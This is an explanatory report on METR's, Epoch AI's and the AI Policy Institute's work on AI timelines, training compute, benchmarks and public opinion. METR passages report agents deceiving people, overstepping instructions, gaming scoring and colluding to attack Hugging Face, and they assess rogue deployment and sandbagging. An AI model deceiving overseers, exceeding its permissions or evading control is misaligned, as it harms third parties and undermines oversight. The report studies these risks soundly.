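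Nguyen and Fithian made this worry precise by reanalyzing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumed. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so later models passed through this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they argue that equal steps on the chart do not represent equal gains in ability.

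METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow has held up better than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time itself.

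*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. METR had not measured these models, so Naam used estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times Google's. Converting from one index to another adds error, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But conversion error alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large, and they are strong evidence against using METR's chart to predict when AI will do a given amount of real work.

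### The developers who thought they were faster

METR itself has found a similar gap. In July 2025 it published a randomized controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. The developers believed AI had made them faster.

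This result seemed to conflict with METR's own chart, according to which the models could do an hour's work. To investigate, METR gave some of the trial's tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Code can pass the tests and still fall short of what a project's maintainers will accept. The developers in the trial also knew their projects well, so they resembled METR's maintainers more than its contractors.

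METR described the trial as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. Developers new to a project might have gained from the same tools, and the tools have since improved. METR later collected more data with newer tools, which it discussed around the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The data pointed toward a speed-up, though METR was unsure of its size. The trial's more lasting lesson is probably that self-reports can be unreliable, since the developers were wrong even about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down.

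METR has also introduced the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the human above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, though the apparent gains of two of them turned out to be noise. Unlike the time horizon, this measure accounts for partial progress and the cost of computing.

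### From testing models to assessing companies

While the chart was making METR famous, its work with companies was changing. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to establish whether the test results could be misleading. METR used an automated review of the model's written reasoning to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and concluded that it probably wasn't. That autumn, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. METR was also planning industry-wide assessments.

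A test just before release comes too late for some of the risks that worry METR, as Barnes argued in 2023. Companies use their best models internally for months before they sell them, and a model could try to escape human control during that time.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was a first attempt to assess companies instead of individual model releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and supplied confidential information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report.

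The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which was a real advance on the GPT-4 pilot. They could redact or anonymize their own confidential information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved its material, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then left. METR said that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the design and some of its judgments.

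In the report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This is close to the self-replication that ARC Evals tested for in 2023, except that the agents would start on the developer's own computers. METR organized its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months.

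When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The finding about motive therefore rests mostly on agents cutting corners to complete tasks, rather than trying to escape human control.

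A case of the first kind occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. OpenAI's terms were tighter than those for the risk report, since the researchers could not query the main model. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored. This resembled the cheating METR had seen in its own evaluations, but here it harmed another company.

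METR's next assessment covered a single company in more depth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation, which METR published on 5 November 2026, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

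METR also gathered estimates from Anthropic's staff, who thought on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That number deserves little weight after the 2025 trial. The benchmark trend is better evidence because it does not depend on how productive people feel, but as with every benchmark in this section, it may overstate progress on work that is hard to score.

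Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's notice that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, compared the assessment with Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

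## Epoch: data on the growth of AI training compute

Epoch AI, which produced the capabilities index that METR used to measure Anthropic's acceleration, began by recording how much computation went into training each notable AI model.

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, volunteers began gathering data on hundreds of machine learning models in 2021 because they thought the industry relied too much on hype. In February 2022 six of them, most based at different universities, published a paper on trends in training compute. Its success led the six and a software engineer, Edu Roldán, to found Epoch that April, with Jaime Sevilla as director. Rethink Priorities was the fiscal sponsor until early 2025, when Epoch became an independent nonprofit with its own board. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* lists a staff of 13, some part-time, and a first grant of $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy.

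In its June 2022 launch post, Epoch AI said it hoped to inform the decisions of grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. Its stated mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, which was also Ajeya Cotra's question. Half of its research agenda was to gather data on trends, and the other half was to build forecasting models with that data. Two of its first publications were reading guides to existing forecasts, including Cotra's. Epoch therefore started out partly as a supplier to the strategy researchers, and it still is one. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, told Epoch in 2025 that the funder often took numbers from Epoch's reports for its own analysis of timelines.

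### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers often don't publish the number of operations used to train a model, so Epoch has to estimate it. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods, both largely taken from a 2018 OpenAI analysis.

The first counts the arithmetic. When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each of its parameters takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. In training, the computer must also work backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total is six operations per parameter per token. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. Then

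C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so N should include only the active parameters.

The second method starts from the hardware. If a developer runs n chips for t seconds, each with a peak speed of p operations per second, then

C ≈ n × p × t × u,

where u is utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is always below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs. Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information, since the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization.

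Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published enough for both calculations. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

For the hardware check, Meta reports in its model card that training took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.11 × 10^11 seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At full speed the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. At 30% to 50% utilization, they would have performed 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25. The first estimate falls within that range, at about 35% utilization.

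Both methods put the model above the European Union's line of 10^25 FLOP and below the 10^26 in the US executive order of 2023. They agree this well because Meta was open about its inputs. Epoch gives every entry in its database one of three confidence ratings, each with a 90% range. For an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25, the ranges would be:

| Rating | Error in either direction | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
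| Confident | factor of 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 3.8 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^27 |

Under Epoch's rules, the compute estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is rated "confident". Even the error range for that rating extends slightly past the American threshold, though the real error is surely much smaller when the developer has published both parameter and token counts. One missing detail can move an entry to a lower confidence category. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical model for a week on one chip but did not report the number format, which alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

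An error of this size matters little for a trend that covers many models and many orders of magnitude, but it matters much more to a regulator deciding whether a particular model is above a legal threshold.

### The 2022 paper

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues compiled data on 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952, about three times as many as any earlier study. They plotted the logarithm of each system's training compute against its publication date and fitted straight lines. If a line rises by b orders of magnitude per year, compute doubles every 12 × log₁₀(2)/b months, or roughly 3.6/b. For example, a slope of 0.6 means compute doubles every six months.

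Their main results divide the history into an era before deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), the deep learning era, and a separate line of very large models that starts with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015:

| Period and type of model | Models | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 months |
| 2010 to 2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
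| September 2015 to 2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

Until 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. After that, training compute grew far faster than chips improved, which means developers were spending more on each model.

The paper also helped to explain why earlier estimates of compute growth disagreed. OpenAI's 2018 analysis of 15 systems had found a doubling time of 3.4 months. Alex Lyzhov later found that growth had almost stopped, since GPT-3 in 2020 used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that both analyses had small samples and assumed a single trend. If the big companies jumped to a higher trend line around 2016, a study that included the jump would show very fast growth, while a comparison of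 two models on the higher line could easily show very little.

The division between regular and large models is the weak point. Sevilla and colleagues first decided by intuition which systems belonged to the large-scale group, then justified the choice with a statistical cutoff. They said they were not confident in the distinction. Selecting 19 large models instead of 16 gave a doubling time of 10.7 months, with an interval from 7.9 to 25.6 months. Regulators are mostly interested in these large models, and the choice of trend matters in practice, since a tenfold increase in training compute takes 19 months at the regular-scale rate and 33 months at the large-scale rate.

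Later data favor the faster rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, from 2025, estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown 4.8-fold per year since 2020, doubling every 5.3 months. The 2022 paper noted that the apparent slowdown among large models might be noise, and it probably was, at least in part. Epoch doesn't assume that the faster rate will last. It attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to build bigger clusters, or link more of them together, even faster than they do now to maintain the growth rate.

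### Estimating models that companies keep secret

Epoch's method works best when developers publish how they trained their models. In 2022, enough developers still did this for Epoch to assemble a good sample of the largest models. OpenAI then released GPT-4 without giving its size, training data or hardware. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative entry, because the estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Epoch had no estimate for OpenAI's o1, a leading model of late 2024. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), an Epoch analysis of benchmark results, had to leave out o1 and many other top performers because they lacked compute estimates.

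In 2023 Epoch published an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, asking developers to report their compute consistently. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, which introduced the piece, argued that reporting would improve forecasts and give regulators a tangible basis for regulation. The largest companies mostly disclosed less instead. In 2024 Epoch's staff added more than 1,200 models to the database but only about 170 estimates of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*.

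When other information is scarce, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds how much compute would produce the model's score. It then combines the results from many benchmarks with whatever is known about the developer's hardware. For leading models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or better, to keep the comparison fair.

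This last step makes the estimates weak. If a company gets more ability out of the same compute through better training, the method will overestimate the size of its training run. Researchers also can't use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch marks them so that researchers can filter them out. This is awkward for policy because the public record is least reliable for some of the models that compute rules are most likely to cover.

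### Did Epoch's data shape the thresholds?

When Epoch launched in June 2022, it reported that Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD had already featured the 2022 paper. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* presents this kind of data in a public chart with an explanation of what a FLOP is, so a journalist or a legislator's assistant can use it.

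The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model above a compute threshold to assess and reduce the model's systemic risk. The US executive order of October 2023 set a main threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed that September, and New York's RAISE Act both use the 10^26 threshold. The California law also counts compute used for fine-tuning and other later modifications. Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so even a perfectly accurate entry in its main compute column could differ from the legal total.

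There is no good evidence that Epoch's data produced these thresholds, and Epoch doesn't take credit for one in its reports for 2023, 2024 or 2025. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* claims a direct impact on government policies, but the work it describes is more modest. Epoch consulted for the UK's technology department, which discussed Epoch's work in a paper on frontier AI, and for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. It also submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. The European consultation is the strongest hint of a link, because the EU was negotiating its compute threshold that year, but Epoch doesn't say that the threshold came up.

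Personal connections may have mattered more. Lennart Heim, an Epoch co-founder and the 2022 paper's second author, was responsible for working out what Epoch's findings meant for policy. His main job was leading research on compute at RAND, a think tank that advises the US government. The idea of regulating by compute could plausibly have reached officials through him, though this doesn't show who chose 10^25 or 10^26.

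Citations are much easier to document. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, cited Epoch's data, and the Congressional Budget Office discussed Epoch's report on whether scaling could continue to 2030. *Advanced AI*, a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, named Epoch's work on compute trends as one of its two most valuable sources and recommended that the EU make more use of compute in governing AI. But the European Parliament had already approved the AI Act, so the report could not have influenced the Act's original threshold.

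Epoch's account of its work in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026) lists paid consultations with the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and with the UK AI Security Institute. It also quotes Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy organization, who used Epoch's database of computing clusters to compare Germany's capacity with the rest of the world's. Fox said the resulting report informed conversations with senior policymakers. This is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, but Fox doesn't describe any decision that changed.

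Epoch's role is clearer once a government has set a compute threshold. When the 2023 order came out, Epoch checked its database against the special rule for biological models. It found one protein model above the threshold, and it was unclear how the rule treated models fine-tuned on biological data or trained on a mixture of data. Epoch also projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, depending on the scenario. Governments have few other sources for estimating how many models their rules will cover.

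### Is compute a good trigger?

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, as Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023. In Denain's comparison, recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Small 3 outperformed older models trained with the same compute.

Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Epoch. With Open Philanthropy and the University of California, Berkeley, it surveyed techniques for improving a model after its main training. Several gave the same gain in performance as training with 10 to 100 times more compute, and they typically cost less than a tenth as much as the original training, often less than a hundredth. A separate Epoch study found that developers could get a similar gain by using 10 to 1,000 times more compute each time the model answers. With such improvements, a model just below the European threshold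 could perform some tasks as well as an unimproved model above the American one.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold also keeps growing. At 4.8-fold growth per year, frontier models' training compute increases tenfold in about 18 months, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds. A rule written for a few of the largest developers will in time apply to many more. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) notes that keeping such a rule's scope limited means raising the threshold, although Epoch makes no official policy recommendations. But raising it makes the first problem worse. As training methods improve, developers may soon need far fewer operations to match a model that was dangerous at 10^26, and a higher threshold would exempt these newer models.

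Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is one of the few possible triggers for a rule about models not yet trained, because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it. Compute is also a single number, and because training runs above a high threshold are expensive, such a threshold spares universities and small companies. The Centre for Future Generations concedes that the EU's method of classifying models may be imperfect but considers it the best currently available.

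The reply is convincing for a rule that uses compute to decide who must report or run tests, but it doesn't justify treating models below the threshold as safe. European law partly accounts for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. A law that fixes the threshold at 10^26 and isn't updated offers less protection against misclassified models and an outdated threshold.

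Enforcement is a separate difficulty because outsiders often don't know how much compute a developer used. If Epoch's estimate for a closed model could be wrong by a factor of 31, it can give reason to suspect that the developer should have reported the model, but it can seldom prove it. To check whether a company has complied, a government would need access to its records.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

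Since 2024 Epoch has put much of its effort into measuring what models can do. That November it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. It later opened a public hub for benchmark results, some from developers and other evaluators and some from tests Epoch runs itself. This work makes sense given the objection to compute thresholds, and it brought Epoch closer to what METR does. METR has funded Epoch to develop a benchmark of long software projects.

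Benchmarks can quickly become too easy, however. Epoch expected the research-level problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, to remain difficult. As of January 2026, AI models had collectively solved 17 of its 48 private problems. In June, Epoch disclosed that it had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a revised set. Earlier scores were therefore based on a flawed test. By September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

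The Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in October 2025, is meant to outlast individual benchmarks. Epoch based it on a method it developed with researchers at Google DeepMind, who commissioned the work. Models from different years are hard to compare because they have mostly been tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 may have scores on ten benchmarks that would be trivial for a 2026 model, and the 2026 model may have scores on benchmarks too hard for GPT-4. If enough models in between have been tested on some of each, a statistical model can put all of them on one scale.

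The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

s = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With an α of 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score about 73%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that fit all the known scores best, so each score helps to determine both how capable the model is and how hard the benchmark is. The index covers more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores per model.

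The index's units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. On Epoch's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch used the index to find that AI progress may have sped up around April 2024. METR's time horizons also suggest faster growth since 2024, but the two measures are less independent than they look because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

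An average over many benchmarks is harder to distort than a single score, but if most of the benchmarks share a bias, the index will too. A model trained to do well on tests in general would score higher on the index without becoming as useful as its score implies. This matters more as others use the index in their own work. Besides Naam and METR, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used it to estimate software progress.

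### Data centers seen from above

In 2025 Epoch also began to track the data centers where companies train and run their models. Its Frontier Data Centers project uses satellite images and construction permits to estimate each site's computing capacity, power use and completion date. In September 2026 Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts.

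A company can keep a model's parameter count secret much more easily than it can hide a data center that uses as much power as a city. The number of chips at a site also gives an upper limit on the training compute available there, using the same hardware formula that Epoch applies to models. It doesn't show how much of that capacity went to one training run rather than to experiments or serving customers, so it can't replace a developer's own figures. But site capacity may be more useful than those figures to a government that is planning electricity supply or trying to tell how far ahead a foreign competitor is.

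By the end of 2025, Epoch had 21 full-time staff and had completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations in a year. It had also published a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy and run polls on AI use. Two of its co-founders had left to do quite different work. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, and Tamay Besiroglu started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. Epoch still describes data as the backbone of its work, and its free public database of AI models now has more than 3,200 entries.

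Its plans for that database may suit forecasters better than regulators. For 2026, Epoch said it would prioritize models at the very frontier and give less attention to others. But as the frontier advances, a fixed regulatory threshold covers more models that are no longer near it. Epoch already warns that its projections probably undercount these models, because they are less likely to be documented publicly or to meet its standard for notability.

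## The AI Policy Institute: opinion polls as an argument for regulation

The AI Policy Institute has made policy recommendations from the start, unlike Epoch, which makes no official ones. Daniel Colson, the institute's co-founder and executive director, introduced it on 9 August 2023 with a poll of American voters and a call for regulation. He had co-founded Reserve, a company that offers financial services in places with high inflation, and had spent about half his career researching sociology, military theory and catastrophic risk.

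In its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the AI Policy Institute wrote that the field lacked an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to recommend legislation. It planned to use polling to establish itself as an expert on AI safety, build relationships with lawmakers and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It reasoned that most voters wanted to slow AI down, so politicians had an incentive to support policies that would do so.

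The institute uses polling to argue for regulation. It called its information nonpartisan, but it was never neutral about policy. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, but an organization that wants to shape opinion as well as measure it has a reason to prefer whichever wording produces the largest majority, so the wording of its questions deserves a close look.

### How the institute makes a poll

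The institute commissioned the first poll from YouGov, a polling firm, which questioned 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023. YouGov draws respondents from a panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys, rather than at random from the whole population. Its *AI Technologies* (2023), a survey from the following month, used sample matching, which selects panel members who resemble a representative target sample in characteristics such as age, race and education.

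Pollsters then weight the answers to correct for groups that are still too large or too small in the sample. If people without a degree make up 60% of voters but only 50% of respondents, each of their answers counts 1.2 times and each graduate's answer counts 0.8 times. The institute weights its recent polls by gender, race, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election. It also adjusts for whether respondents passed attention checks, questions meant to catch people who click without reading.

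The results come as toplines, which give the percentage choosing each answer, and crosstabs, which break the answers down by party or other groups. Staff then pick a few figures for a press release. The July 2023 survey led to two releases. The second, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes, international standards*, covered specific policies. For example, 65% supported and 11% opposed requiring developers to show that advanced models are safe before releasing them.

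Each release gives a margin of error. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest when p is one half, so for the first poll it would be

1.96 × √(0.25/1,001) ≈ 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points.

The release gave a margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points, while a simple random sample of 1,001 people would have a margin of ±3.1. The poll's margin is larger because weighting makes some answers count more than others, which reduces precision. Statisticians measure this loss by the design effect, the square of the ratio between the two margins. Here it is (3.3/3.1)², or about 1.13, so the 1,001 respondents gave about as much precision as 880 people chosen at random.

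Later polls needed heavier correction. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, has a margin of error of ±4.2 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.85. This isn't unusual, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for its survey of 1,320 adults that summer. But the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) has a margin of ±5.2 points on 1,000 Californians. Its design effect is about 2.8, which makes it only as precise as a random sample of roughly 355.

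The margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled. It doesn't cover the possibility that people who join survey panels think differently about technology from people of the same age and education who don't. It also leaves out the effects of question wording, question order, and respondents who make up an opinion on the spot.

The margin of error also applies only to the whole sample. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down a February 2026 poll of 3,969 likely voters in eight states. The overall margin is ±2.1 points, but the Alaskan sample included only 46 Democrats, whose margin would be about ±14 points even without weighting. According to the table, 88% of these Democrats were women, which is surely not true of Alaska's Democrats in general.

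### 72% or 82%, 83% or 86%

The AI Policy Institute has published different figures for two headline results of its first poll. In the launch release, it wrote that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. Its home page now gives 82% and 8%. The release also gives two figures for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% at the top and 86% further down.

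The toplines resolve both discrepancies. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that a research group kept up to date until early 2024, transcribes them and shows that the institute had asked about the pace of AI in several ways:

| Wording in the July 2023 poll | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately" or "We should speed up development", after brief arguments | 82% | 8% |
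| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" or "We should more quickly develop and deploy" it | 72% | 12% |
| "It would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% |

The release combined the 72% from one question with the 8% from another. The correct pairs are 82% against 8% and 72% against 12%. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which reported the results first, repeated the mixed pair, while the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gave a correct one. The institute's home page now pairs the numbers correctly but mislabels them, since 82% of respondents chose to "go slowly and deliberately", which somebody content with the present pace could also choose.

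On the catastrophe question, 28% of respondents thought an accident extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. These add up to 86%, so the 83% figure, which was still on the home page in late 2026, was probably a slip.

Neither error changes the overall picture much. The way the institute grouped the answers matters more. The 86% includes people who thought a catastrophe only "somewhat" likely, and without them the figure is 53%. In the release, the institute also reported that 76% of voters believe AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The question asked how concerned voters were about such a threat, and the total includes the 33% who were somewhat concerned, which is a weaker position than believing in it.

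### What other pollsters found

Other surveys from 2023 also found a cautious public. GovAI researchers asked people in the United States and Europe whether AI requires careful management. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reports that 91% of the American respondents agreed and 3% disagreed. This supports the institute's finding that the public is cautious but gives little indication of how cautious, because someone who wanted faster progress could also agree.

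Rethink Priorities (2023) provides a better test. On 14 April 2023 it asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some AI research, after showing them arguments for and against. It used more neutral wording than an earlier YouGov poll, to make respondents less likely to guess which answer the pollster wanted. It found 51% in favor and 25% against, almost exactly what the institute found three months later for a legally enforced pause.

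But Rethink Priorities also found that about half its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, and that 71% worried only a little or not at all about its effects in their daily lives. Many respondents evidently supported a pause without being very alarmed.

Results also depend on whether respondents can say that the current pace is fine. In March 2023 the research firm Public First offered "continue around the same pace" as an answer, and 39% chose it, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% to accelerate. In the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought its pace was fine and 2.5% thought it too slow. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* offered only "going faster" and "going slower", so people who were content with the pace or had no opinion had to choose one, and 83% of respondents chose slower.

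The same is true of questions about feelings. The institute offered five answers from excited to concerned, with "totally neutral" in the middle, and found 62% concerned and 21% excited. A few weeks later, the Pew Research Center offered "equally concerned and excited" as a choice, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned (*Survey question wording and topline*, 2023).

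Recent poll results are closer to the institute's original claims. In YouGov (2026), a survey from May and June that offered a middle answer, 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 22% thought the pace was about right and 1% thought it was too slow. Gallup found that about 80% of adults, including majorities of both parties, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower AI development. Only 9% prioritized speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored careful development and 2 in 10 favored rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

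The institute was right that far more Americans want AI to slow down than speed up, but the size of the majority is much less certain. In 2023 a pollster could report that anywhere from a third to four fifths of the public wanted a slowdown, depending on the question. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of this research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, also found that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

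### Leading questions and weak opinions

Some of the institute's questions ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. Survey researchers have long found that some respondents tend to agree with any statement they see, particularly if they know little about the subject. Most of the institute's statements favor caution, so this agreement bias would push its results in that direction.

It probably doesn't account for most of the majority, though. In the first poll, 62% agreed that slowing AI would be good, but 72% chose slowing down when they had two statements to compare. Respondents to the *AIPI Survey* were also willing to disagree. Given the statement that it didn't matter to them whether AI had generated something they were reading or watching, 66% disagreed and 24% agreed.

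One-sided premises are a bigger problem. In the June 2026 poll, respondents first read that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and then that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. They could give only one answer to both claims, and 84% agreed. Somebody who doubted the risk but thought Congress should look into it had no good way to answer. Other questions in the poll included arguments on both sides and got smaller majorities, such as 59% for government safety testing of AI models, with 23% opposed. The questions were about different policies, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the premise exactly.

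Three polls from April 2023 give a rough measure of how question wording affects support for a pause in AI development. According to AI Impacts, YouGov first described the case for a six-month pause and found 69% in favor and 13% opposed. In a follow-up with modified questions, support fell to 58% and opposition rose to 23%. Rethink Priorities presented arguments from both sides and found 51% in favor and 25% opposed. The lead for a pause shrank from 56 points in the first poll to 26 in the Rethink Priorities poll, though some of this may come from differences between the samples.

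The institute's 2023 question on licensing had a related flaw. It covered a single policy that would require licenses for developers, safety evaluations of all advanced models, and audits by independent experts. Respondents supported the policy by 64% to 13%, but this result doesn't show how many would support audits without licenses.

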